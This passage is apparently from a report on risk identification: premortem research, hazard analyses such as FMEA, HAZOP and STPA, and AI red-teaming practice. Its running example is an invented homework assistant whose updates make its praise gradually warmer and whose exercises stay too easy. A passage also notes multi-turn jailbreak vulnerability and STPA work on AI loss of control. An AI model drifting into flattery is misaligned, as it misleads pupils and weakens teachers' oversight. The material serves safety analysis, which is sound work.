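In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the usual procedure. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

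Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the research, that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. They found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. If one team lists ten reasons and another lists thirteen, the three extra reasons could include the problem that later causes the project to fail, or they could all restate one vague reason, such as "poor communication".

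Others have repeated the figure in even looser forms. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a paper by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, says that a premortem increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* gives the figure as a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes. A company relying on these versions might expect a premortem to find nearly a third more of its real problems, but the 1989 study did not measure whether people found more real problems.

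Longer lists could still help with slow causes. In the recall model described earlier, the red-teamer's first five causes include 1.34 slow ones on average. A list 30% longer would have six or seven causes. If she is equally likely to stop at either number, the average rises to 2.10, an increase of 57%.

That calculation assumes that the premortem only takes people further down the same list, but it could also change what comes to mind. The word "spectacularly" suggests a scandal or an accident. EFCOG's version is more lurid, with lawsuits, dismissals and a failure so bad that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street. A slow failure, such as pupils writing slightly worse each term, is unlikely to lead to any of this. People already tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death compared with quiet ones, so the standard wording may steer them away from slow failures.

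It doesn't rule them out, though. In one session Klein describes, an executive suggested a sustainability project had failed because interest waned after the chief executive retired. Another said a government agency had revised its policies, which weakened the business case. Waning interest is a slow cause, but the policy change is more like the new exam syllabus in the homework example, because it comes late and acts at once. These two anecdotes don't show how often people name such causes.

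Another of Klein's stories suggests that a premortem can also bring out things people know but have kept quiet about. A team was preparing algorithms for military planners, and a member who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of them wouldn't easily fit on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. An AI developer's staff may also keep quiet about slow causes. Someone who suspects that each update makes the assistant's praise a little warmer might not want to say so to the colleagues who approved the updates, particularly if users like the praise. A premortem gives her an excuse to mention it, but it can't help if nobody has noticed the change.

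### Less confidence, and different reasons

Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, in one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed, a technique called a premortem, reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Veinott and her colleagues thought the premortem worked because participants treat failure as certain and give only reasons for it.

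Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in the poster *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups. (The reported figures for this comparison are F = 0.85 and p = .772, but an F of 0.85 would mean a p of about .36, so one figure is probably a misprint. The difference is not significant either way.) They also say the procedure led to better idea generation, but they report results only for confidence and self-rated understanding.

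A loss of confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it isn't evidence of a better list. One vivid jailbreak could make a team doubt its product. The exercise may also make any failure seem likely. *Hindsight Bias*, a review in Perspectives on Psychological Science, explains that people can mistake how easily they understand a past outcome for how likely it was beforehand. A premortem asks people to treat an imaginary failure as a past outcome, so a neat explanation might lower their confidence even if it is wrong.

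Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, examined the content of people's reasons as well as their confidence. They ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or predicted how many anagrams they would solve. They then listed at least two reasons for an imagined failure, an imagined success, or an outcome the researchers had not described as good or bad. Some studies also had a group that listed no reasons.

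The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it blamed more of their failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The groups did not differ in how much they then did to improve their results.

The wording of a prompt can therefore change the kind of cause people name. If developers respond like these participants, a premortem on the homework assistant could list lazy pupils, careless teachers and an unhelpful exam board. It might leave out the two slow causes in the example that are the developer's own decisions (a memory that keeps exercises too easy, and updates that make praise warmer). The same bias could also affect how a listed cause is worded. "Pupils stop trying" sounds like a problem for the school, whereas "the assistant gives a hint before the pupil has tried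 anything" is something the developer can change.

People in these studies were predicting their own performance and had a reason to protect their self-image. An outside red-teamer with no stake in the product might be less likely to excuse its flaws.

### Whether a premortem produces better risks

The strongest evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

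A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. Premortem teams identified significantly more of these and recommended better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check whether teams anticipated the "black swan" risks (hard to predict and potentially catastrophic) that people missed at the time. Premortem teams did better on this too.

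That last comparison is much closer to what a red team needs than a count of reasons, because it checks a list against something that went wrong. However, 101 people in teams of this size make 17 to 25 teams, so only about ten teams used each technique, and all of them worked on the same case. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, his dissertation on the same research, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

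The scoring may also undervalue slow causes. "Pupils practise less" might score high on plausibility but low on creativity, and would then not count as a quality risk however much harm it did. Black swans are also a poor proxy for slow causes, since a slow cause can be quite predictable. A torpedo scenario probably leaves less room for slow harm than a product people use every day.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) covers a setting closer to software development. Ten teams with 68 members in total held premortems early in a year-long game project. On average, a team identified 17.8 different reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to address them. The reasons were mainly about carrying out the design, communication within the team, and games that were too complex, such as those with too many levels.

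Excess complexity is arguably a slow cause, because each extra level looks manageable and the problem comes from their total. The teams did think of this, and most identified solutions, but surprisingly few of them scaled back their designs. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the premortem helped them see the problem.

### Going through a list by category

A team can also look for risks under one heading at a time. EFCOG's paper describes this approach at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site where teams usually begin with a premortem. They later divide the project into "assessable elements" such as design, permitting, construction and testing, and sort the premortem's risks into these. They then look for more risks under each element, with the help of guide lists and standard sets of risk topics.

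Of the 425 risks that reached project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the other 112 from later reviews by category. The reviews seem to find risks that premortems miss, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to the categories. Teams also knew more about their projects by then, and EFCOG suggests both explanations. The two counts aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the premortems came first and could pick up all the obvious risks, which reviews might also have found if teams had started with them.

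EFCOG's claims about efficiency also need care. Its 39 premortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each in about three hours. It says other methods produce a fraction of this but gives no comparable count for any of them. Many of the 1,232 may have been duplicates or too minor to keep. The paper grades risks from 19 projects, and premortems on projects averaged 34 risks each, which would give about 650 for 19 projects. If the 313 risks in the registers came from those same projects, only about half of the risks from the premortems reached the registers.

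The contractors graded risks by severity and found similar proportions of serious and minor ones from both methods, but they did not record how long the causes took to act. How much categories help people find slow causes must depend partly on the categories used. Headings such as "wrong answers", "privacy" and "security" would probably add more fast causes to the homework assistant's list. "What the assistant remembers" and "how teachers' habits change" would be more promising, but people have to suspect slow failures in those areas before they can write such headings.

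A list with headings for the stages of a product's life, such as the launch, the first month and the first exam, can still miss problems that build up gradually. For example, the assistant's exercises could be only slightly too easy in every stage, and a team looking at each stage separately would find nothing worth listing. A developer who compares each update only with the previous one makes the same mistake. An additional heading for anything that accumulates from one stage to the next would help.

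Checklists can also become well regarded before anyone has tested whether they improve the lists people make. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons et al., 2018) presents a checklist for the aerospace industry, based on research about biases and validated through surveys of expert judgement. Such surveys can show whether experts find a checklist sensible, but researchers would have to compare lists made with and without it to find out whether it helps people identify missing causes.

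### Asking about a later date

People who run premortems choose very different dates for the imaginary failure. The consultancy McKinsey describes a technology company whose team imagined looking six months ahead in a crystal ball. FM magazine's *The premortem* (2012) suggests a year, and EFCOG tells facilitators to place the team in the "far distant future". These examples of practice don't test which date works best.

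The date set for a premortem can exclude some causes. In the homework example, a date six months after launch would leave out the syllabus change at eight months, and probably the teachers who read fewer essays after two terms. A date one year after launch would include all ten causes.

A later date doesn't necessarily make people think of slower causes, though. If the leader says that the assistant failed after a year, someone can still answer that it leaked pupils' addresses in the eleventh month, which is a sudden failure that happens late. A prompt such as "nobody could find a single bad reply, so what had been building up?" is more direct, because it rules out failures that one output can show.

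The premortem may have little to do with time, even though researchers call its method "prospective hindsight". In the 1989 comparison that Collins describes, one group treated an event as certain and the other as possible. Certainty alone could explain why the first group gave more reasons, even if nobody thought harder about what happens over a year.

There is some evidence that time affects which causes people use to explain success and failure. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* reports two studies. In one, people imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. In the other, which included a time delay, students explained their own exam results. The paper concludes that explanations undergo a "stability shift" over time. Stable causes, such as low ability, last, while unstable causes, such as luck, can change.

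Stable causes differ from slow ones. A wrong formula stored permanently in the assistant is a stable cause, but the first pupil to ask still gets a wrong answer. Pupils gradually giving up is a slow cause because their effort keeps declining. Also, the study was about how people explain personal success and failure, so it provides little evidence about what they would put on a list of ways a system could fail.

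A very distant date could even shorten the list. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which people felt more certain about the cause of a negative event when it seemed further in the past. People who thought about the event more abstractly also identified fewer possible causes. A premortem asks people to look back on an imagined failure, and if they look back from the far future they might settle for one general reason, such as "schools became too dependent on AI". This is an inference from research on past events, but it supports choosing the earliest date by which the slow causes could have become visible.

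None of these studies compares the failure causes people list with and without a time prompt. Asking "What fails after a year?" is sensible, but the studies do not estimate how many slow-onset causes it would recover.

### When a long list makes failure seem unlikely

Asking for more causes may have a drawback. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied 227 students who had a real exam. They asked some students to list either 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well, or badly, in the exam. The others listed nothing. Some students took part 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before it, and some just after learning their grades.

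People who had to list 12 things managed 9.9 on average and rated the difficulty at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who listed 3. The difficulty then affected their confidence. Just before the exam, students who had tried to list 12 ways to fail were more confident than those who had listed nothing, rating their chance of success at 8.0 on average, compared with 7.0.

Predictions about studying followed the same pattern. The table gives the average of two predictions, in days: how early students would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it. A higher number means a more optimistic prediction.

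| What students listed 28 days before the exam | Predicted study completion (days) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| 3 ways to do badly | 1.1 |
| 12 ways to do badly | 4.5 |
| 3 ways to do well | 4.7 |
| 12 ways to do well | 1.4 |
| For comparison: what other students reported just before the exam | 0.3 |

Listing three ways to do badly made students much more realistic, but listing twelve did not. Sanna and Schwarz's explanation, which fits the availability heuristic, is that students who listed twelve took the difficulty of finding them as a sign that failure was unlikely.

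So a prompt might get people to list more slow causes while also convincing them that slow failures are unlikely. This risk could be especially high for slow causes if they are harder to recall than fast ones. Naming even three might then feel difficult, and "name three slow causes" could have the effect that "name twelve" had on the students.

This seems to conflict with the premortem, which asks for every reason people can think of and still lowers confidence. But a premortem sets no target. People can stop when ideas become hard to find, so they may never feel they are struggling. Gandhi and colleagues asked for only two or more reasons. If this explanation is right, a premortem protects against false confidence by letting people stop at about the point where slow causes start to become common in the recall model.

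A team could avoid this trade-off by having one person list twelve causes and another, who did not have to think of them, judge how likely each one is. Sanna and Schwarz did not test this. They measured only students' confidence and predictions, not whether later items on a list differed from earlier ones.

### Examples that narrow the list or weaken a category

Showing a team an example of a slow cause to prompt more could make other slow causes harder to recall, because of the part-set cueing effect described earlier. By analogy with Roediger's word lists, the heading "what builds up over months" might elicit more slow causes alone than with three examples underneath it.

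The analogy could fail if the team has never considered slow causes at all. The benefit of using one example to show people what the heading means might then outweigh any harm to their recall of other slow causes. A cautious leader can get some of both benefits by collecting everyone's unaided ideas before showing any examples, since ideas collected afterward would no longer be unaided. EFCOG suggests that facilitators may show visual examples and case histories of failed projects before the silent writing begins. If these examples were all accidents, people might find it harder to think of gradual decline.

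The choice of example may also affect how likely a whole category seems. Support theory assumes that naming some of the possibilities in a category never reduces its support, but naming weak ones may do so. Suppose a red-teamer reads "long-term effects", thinks of pupils losing the habit of practice, and gives the category a support of 3. If all the other causes have a support of 9, she would judge the probability of a long-term cause to be 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

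Suppose the line reads "long-term effects, such as pupils copying the assistant's punctuation, and others". She might focus on the punctuation and hardly consider other long-term effects, which would lower the category's support to 1.5. The probability would be 1.5/(9 + 1.5), or about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the premortem studies did not vary how typical the examples were. But a template that gives a trivial example of slow failure could plausibly do more harm than one with no example.

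### A prompt sequence for the homework assistant

The following sequence is meant to apply the findings of these experiments while avoiding the wording that seems to favour dramatic failures. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the support for individual steps varies widely.

| Step | Instruction | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assume failure | "The assistant has been in the school for a year. The school is dropping it because it did pupils more harm than good. Work alone and write down every reason." | Partial. Assuming failure produced more reasons in 1989 and better-rated risks in the torpedo experiment, but not with this wording. |
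| 2. Rule out fast causes | "Nobody could find a single bad reply. What had been building up?" | None. |
| 3. Use headings | "Add anything you can under these headings: what the assistant remembers, what updates change, how pupils work, how teachers work, and what adds up over time." | Weak. EFCOG's reviews by category found further risks, but with no control group. |
| 4. Describe the change | "For each slow cause, say what happens in week one, in week six and after two terms, and what we could measure." | None. |
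| 5. Let someone else judge | "You did not write this list. In how many schools out of 100 would each cause do serious harm?" | Indirect. Sanna and Schwarz found that making a long list can raise confidence, but did not test a separate judge. |
| 6. Return to the list | "What have we learned since last time, and which causes have we still not tested?" | None. |

Who takes part in the first step may matter more than its wording. EFCOG recommends a "wild card", someone with broad experience who isn't directly connected to the project. For this product, a teacher who has watched pupils use an assistant for a term would be a good wild card, since she may know of slow causes that the developer's staff have never encountered. Everyone should write before anyone reads aloud, so that the first few ideas don't shape the rest.

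EFCOG also advises facilitators to move on when fewer than 20% of the team are writing at the same time, though people can still add risks afterwards. In the recall model, the remaining causes are mostly slow by about that point, so it may be better to keep going for a fixed time, say fifteen minutes. Because this will feel harder, the people who write the list shouldn't also judge it in step 5.

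Step 4 asks what happens over time, which is meant to make abstract entries testable. Someone who wrote "pupils become dependent" might answer that pupils try a problem before asking for help in week one, paste in the question without trying it in week six, and leave test questions blank after two terms. A developer can count how many first messages contain an attempt, and could see that number fall within weeks, long before the test results arrive. The question also forces people to say what the assistant contributes, which may counter the tendency to blame everyone but the assistant.

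The last step is common advice. *Pre-Mortem*, a training handout from the US weather service, tells teams to take out the list every three or four months to remind themselves of problems that may be emerging. *Prospective Hindsight Punctuation* (2024), a thesis on project risk, proposes a second session, a "midmortem", at the project's midpoint. For an AI product, a later session can draw on months of use, during which people may have seen a slow cause that nobody could have named at launch, however the prompt was worded.

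A team can return to its list later only if it has kept a written copy. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems in government quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, partly because the results could leak to the press or Congress. AI companies may have similar worries about a document that lists the ways their product could harm children. But while a team can test a fast cause the same afternoon, it may have to wait two terms to test a slow one, and by then it will probably have forgotten the cause if nobody wrote it down.

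## Hazard analyses compared with the failures that followed

Safety engineers list possible failures with hazard analyses, which are slower and stricter than premortems. A team works through a system piece by piece, including pieces that nobody would have thought to mention. Researchers have compared some of these lists with incidents that hospitals recorded, and in two of the comparisons the lists missed more than a third of the incidents. It is much harder to tell from these comparisons how well the methods find slow failures.

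### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a process step by step. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual sequence. A team from several professions chooses a process, usually a high-risk one, and draws it as a flowchart. At each step, the team lists what could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Finally, it recommends changes to reduce the risk.

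Time affects the analysis mainly through the probability score. In the hospitals that Shebl and colleagues studied, a 5 meant one occurrence every six months and a 9 meant one every three or four days. Scoring by frequency works for a wrong dose, which happens on a particular day. It is less clear how to score a pupil who gradually stops trying, since this may happen only once but last ten weeks.

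Slow failures are hard to notice, so the detection score should raise their ranking. Suppose a team scores "the assistant writes a whole essay" 4 for severity, 9 for probability and 2 for detection, which multiply to 72. It scores "pupils stop trying" 7, 3 and 9, which multiply to 189, so the slow failure ranks higher. But if the team scores its probability as 4 instead of 3, the total rises to 252. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying these scores because they only put failures in order, and an 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4.

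The flowchart may be a bigger obstacle than the scores because it normally shows one run through a process, such as a pupil asking a question, getting a hint and writing an answer. It can miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable runs, as can a list organised by the stages of a product's life. A team could add a box for "repeat for a year", but the method doesn't require it.

### HAZOP and its guide words

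The process industries have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) since the 1970s. In a HAZOP, a team pairs each part of a system with a standard set of guide words. In a chemical plant, for example, pairing "temperature" with "more" gives "temperature too high". The team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records them in a table.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. Guiochet applies a version of the method to a robot that helps frail patients stand up. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand without the robot in position and may fall. This one task has nine conditions, and combining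 each with six guide words gives 54 possible deviations.

Four of the eleven words describe when something happens. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, and "before" and "after" refer to the order of events. These words therefore tend to lead a team to fast failures, such as a hint that arrives after the pupil has given up. "Less" is more useful for identifying gradual decline, but it means only a decrease in quantity, so someone on the team has to decide what period the decrease covers.

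The table below shows one worked row for the invented homework assistant, with the function "correct the pupil's error" and the guide word "less".

| Column | Read within one session | Read over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The assistant misses an error in an essay | The assistant corrects a smaller share of errors in March than in September |
| Possible causes | It applies a grammar rule wrongly | It remembers that the pupil dismissed earlier corrections; updates have made it more lenient; the pupil now pastes in less of the working |
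| Consequences | One mistake stays in one essay | The pupil repeats the mistake until it becomes a habit |
| Existing safeguards | The teacher reads the essay | The teacher reads the essay, but may be reading fewer by March |
| Action required | Test the assistant on essays with known errors | Repeat the test every month with new errors of the same kinds, on a fresh account and on one with a growing history |

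Comparing the two accounts helps separate the causes. If only the account with a history gets fewer corrections, the assistant's memory is the likely cause. If both do, an update probably changed the assistant. If neither does, but real pupils' errors still go uncorrected, the pupils may be giving the assistant less information.

As with model updates, the team should compare each result with the first. Suppose the share of errors corrected falls by three percentage points a month, from 90% in September to 72% in March. With 200 errors in each test, the standard error of the difference between two consecutive months is about three points, so one month's fall would look like chance. The whole fall would be nearly five standard errors.

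Reading every row twice would be a lot of work. Applying eleven guide words to an assistant with ten functions already produces 110 rows, and Guiochet warns that HAZOP works less well when a team considers too many deviations. Using the six-month reading only for "more" and "less" would add 20 rows instead of 110. Either way, the slow failure gets into the table because someone chose to look at six months, which the standard guide words don't prompt them to do.

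### STPA and controls that weaken

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s, when engineers were finding that they could not catch some hazards by studying components separately. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, the hazards (conditions that could lead to those losses), and the boundary of the system it will study.
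2. It draws who or what controls what, with arrows down for control actions and up for feedback.
3. For each control action, it considers four ways the action could be unsafe: nobody takes it; somebody takes it and this causes harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it goes on too long or stops too soon.
4. It looks for the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the system.

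In the homework example, one control action is "the teacher reads the pupils' essays". The fourth kind of unsafe action, stopping too soon, points fairly directly to the case where the teacher trusts the assistant and reads less. Step 4 could then explain why she reads less. Perhaps she compared the assistant's feedback with her own in September, correctly judged it good and never checked again, although monthly updates have since changed it.

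STPA therefore gives a team more chances to identify slow failures than the other two methods do. But a teacher who reads thirty essays a week in September and eight in June hasn't stopped reading, so the team will identify the decline only if it treats a weakening control as one that ends too soon and has included the teacher within the system boundary.

### Hospital lists and recorded incidents

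Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009, a team at each hospital analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then took 22 relevant incidents from the trust's database and checked whether the teams had listed the same types of failure.

The teams had listed 13 of the 22 failures (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of failure in the database, and the other two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, before the teams met, so the teams had overlooked failures that their own trust had already recorded.

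None of this shows that FMEA misses slow failures in particular. Shebl and colleagues did not classify the incidents by speed, but an omitted dose and a wrong route are both single events that someone can find on a chart. It may matter more that nothing visibly happens when a dose is omitted. That would fit the earlier finding that people underestimate undramatic causes of death, although this study did not test the explanation.

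The teams also rated failures as more serious and more frequent than the people who reported the incidents did. The reports described minor or no harm, while most of the teams' severity scores were between five and seven out of ten. One failure that a team expected every three or four days was listed in the database as "rare". Either the teams exaggerated or the database was missing many cases.

Radiotherapy departments use FMEA heavily. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, 48 of which used it. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that an FMEA of lung treatment at one UK centre failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents (34%), close to the 41% miss rate for the antibiotics.

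Another radiotherapy project did use incidents that came after the analysis. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes how an incident reporting system was linked to an existing FMEA for more than 15 months. Analysts used the reports to add 16 failure modes that the original team had overlooked. Some slow failures could appear in that time, but analysts would learn only of those that somebody reported.

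The evidence for STPA is more favourable but thinner. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about them at the start. This judgement was made after the incidents, and it doesn't cover how many others STPA would have missed.

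### Two methods in one clinic

Researchers can also test a method without an incident record by checking whether a second method finds the same hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods this way at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA. A matched group of five used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of guided brainstorming with questions such as "What if nobody obtained the patient list?" Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

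| List | Risks | Also on the other list | Partly on the other list | Not on the other list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 (54%) |
| HFMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 (58%) |

The HFMEA group rated 12 of its risks as needing further analysis and gave them the highest risk rating. None of the 12 fully matched a risk on the SWIFT group's list. The methods alone may not explain this, since the groups contained different people and the HFMEA group had six hours while the SWIFT group had two.

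Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks there were in all. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ risks and share m of them, the total is roughly

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If each partial match counts as half, the clinic's two lists shared about 23 risks, so N is about 72 × 61 / 23, or 191. Potts and colleagues got 190 with a slightly refined formula. Together the lists contained about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group found.

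This formula assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If a system has 100 fast risks and 100 slow ones, and two methods each independently find half of the fast risks and a tenth of the slow ones, each list will have 60 risks. On average, the lists will share 26 (25 fast and one slow). The formula then gives a total of about 138, but there are 200 risks. Of the 106 that neither method finds, 81 are slow. If slow risks are harder to find, an estimate like the one for the clinic is too low, and most of the risks it leaves out are slow.

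Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with earlier safety work at the service, including staff interviews and investigations of particular incidents, and found even less overlap. The earlier work had identified communication with other services, especially GPs, as a main problem, but it was largely absent from the two lists, as was quality control of the machines that measure clotting. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the procedure. However, its list included failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

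Again, the researchers did not sort the missed risks by how quickly they develop. Some may well have been slow, since a measuring machine could become less accurate over months and a patient's understanding could fade. Others were sudden, such as needle injuries, which neither group mentioned.

The task diagram's limited scope is a better-supported explanation. The diagram covered only what the service directly controlled, whereas the earlier investigations suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Similarly, if a developer's diagram of the homework assistant covers only what happens on screen, its team could analyse every box thoroughly and still leave out pupils' study habits and teachers' reading.

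### Why a list can look complete

Incident records are a poor standard for judging whether a list includes slow failures, because they miss most harm of every kind. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems caught about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records, and a study in which voluntary reports identified 1% of prescribing errors.

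Slow harm is probably even less likely to be recorded because there may be no incident to report, as with the pupil who stops practising.

This can mislead. Suppose an assistant has 30 fast failures and 20 slow ones, and its incident record contains 20 of the fast failures and none of the slow ones. Two teams have each made a list.

| | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| Fast failures listed, out of 30 | 27 | 21 |
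| Slow failures listed, out of 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Recorded failures listed, out of 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| All failures listed, out of 50 | 29 (58%) | 33 (66%) |

Team D found more of the failures than Team C, including six times as many slow ones, but it gets no credit for them when the lists are judged against the record. Team C's list then looks nearly complete and clearly better, so a company that used the record to choose between the two methods would wrongly choose Team C's.

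So the miss rates of 34% and 41% neither estimate nor bound the miss rate for slow failures. They also count incidents rather than kinds of failure. The nine incidents that the antibiotic teams missed were all omitted doses or doses given by the wrong route, so thinking of omitted doses alone would have raised their score from 13 to 20 out of 22.

A fairer test would use a record in which slow harm could appear. For the homework assistant, that might be pupils' results on tests they take each term without the assistant. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving FMEA teams hospital audits and incident reports while they list failures. That would probably help with omitted doses, but a team can't learn from incident reports about a slow failure that nobody has reported.

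### Hazard analysis of AI systems

Until recently, these methods played only a small part in AI development. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from other industries that AI companies could use against catastrophic risks. They "encouraged" STPA, using what seems to be the mildest of their three levels of endorsement. They left out techniques originally developed for hardware reliability, though they noted that other researchers had already adapted FMEA and HAZOP to AI. They also saw a use for checklists in routine decisions whose risks may add up. Checklists could therefore suit an assistant that changes slightly every month.

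More recently, Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside an AI company and found that the method could identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same family of methods to loss of control over AI systems.

At least one application of STPA has identified drift as a possible cause of harm. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They repeatedly found that harm could occur because a system's behaviour changes over time, through updates, retraining or wider use, until existing safeguards no longer fit. In STPA, this drift is a loss scenario, meaning a cause, rather than a hazard. The researchers say conventional STPA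 doesn't typically consider it because engineers have applied the method to systems with fixed capabilities. They added it to PHASE, their guideline for using STPA on AI.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether STPA finds slow failures. The researchers were already looking for ways AI differs from other technology, and a product team less interested in that question might have missed the pattern. The researchers checked their hazards against published research and with experts, not against later failures. For the sepsis model, there could be no record of harm from use, because clinicians were not yet using its warnings to treat babies.

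Drift also appears in a version of FMEA for AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists "concept drift" among data problems. This usually means that the right answer changes while the model stays the same, as when an exam board revises its syllabus, so it differs from behavioural drift. The paper also mentions weak control over changes and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, known as automation bias, which is closer to the example of the teacher who reads fewer essays. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) includes "version drift" and "multi-step reasoning drift" among fifteen failure modes of language-model applications, but its list is a classification rather than the result of a hazard analysis.

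A team that starts from one of these lists doesn't have to come up with the idea of drift itself, but it still has to work out what could drift in its own product and repeat the analysis as the product changes. Rismani and colleagues advise updating the analysis, especially when the control diagram changes, but a monthly product update that makes praise warmer would not change the diagram.

Repeating the work may also be what companies are least willing to do. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people who work on complex systems or teach others to. They found that formal hazard analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. One interviewee complained that the work never ends, because a team that finishes reviewing a system has to start again. Another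 had tried a new method of their own at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

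## What AI red teams and developers' risk assessments cover

AI developers rely far more on red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than on formal hazard analysis. Researchers have begun to study how people do this testing but have not measured whether testers overlook slow failures. Some have recorded how much of a system's use each test covers, which is most often a single reply.

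### One prompt, one reply

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to make a language model fail. They found 107 suitable people through two websites where researchers share data and code, and invited 76, starting with those whose work was most widely used. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science. We can therefore learn more from the interviews about academic research than about red teams inside companies.

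Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked on single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. The other three studied conversations. One of the nineteen also mentioned his group's paper on conversations, so the split may be a little less sharp. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues consider the focus on single turns a serious gap, and cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns. But five turns take only a few minutes, so that result doesn't cover slow failures. Their analysis of the interviews used 47 detailed codes for topics such as risk categories and the choice of human judges, but none for how quickly harm builds up, so we don't know whether these practitioners ever think about slow failures.

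Twenty of the participants saw red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and some of them used "coverage" to mean how much of that space their tests reach. Even testing every possible prompt would miss some failures that matter, such as when a pupil gradually stops practising, because no single reply contains that failure.

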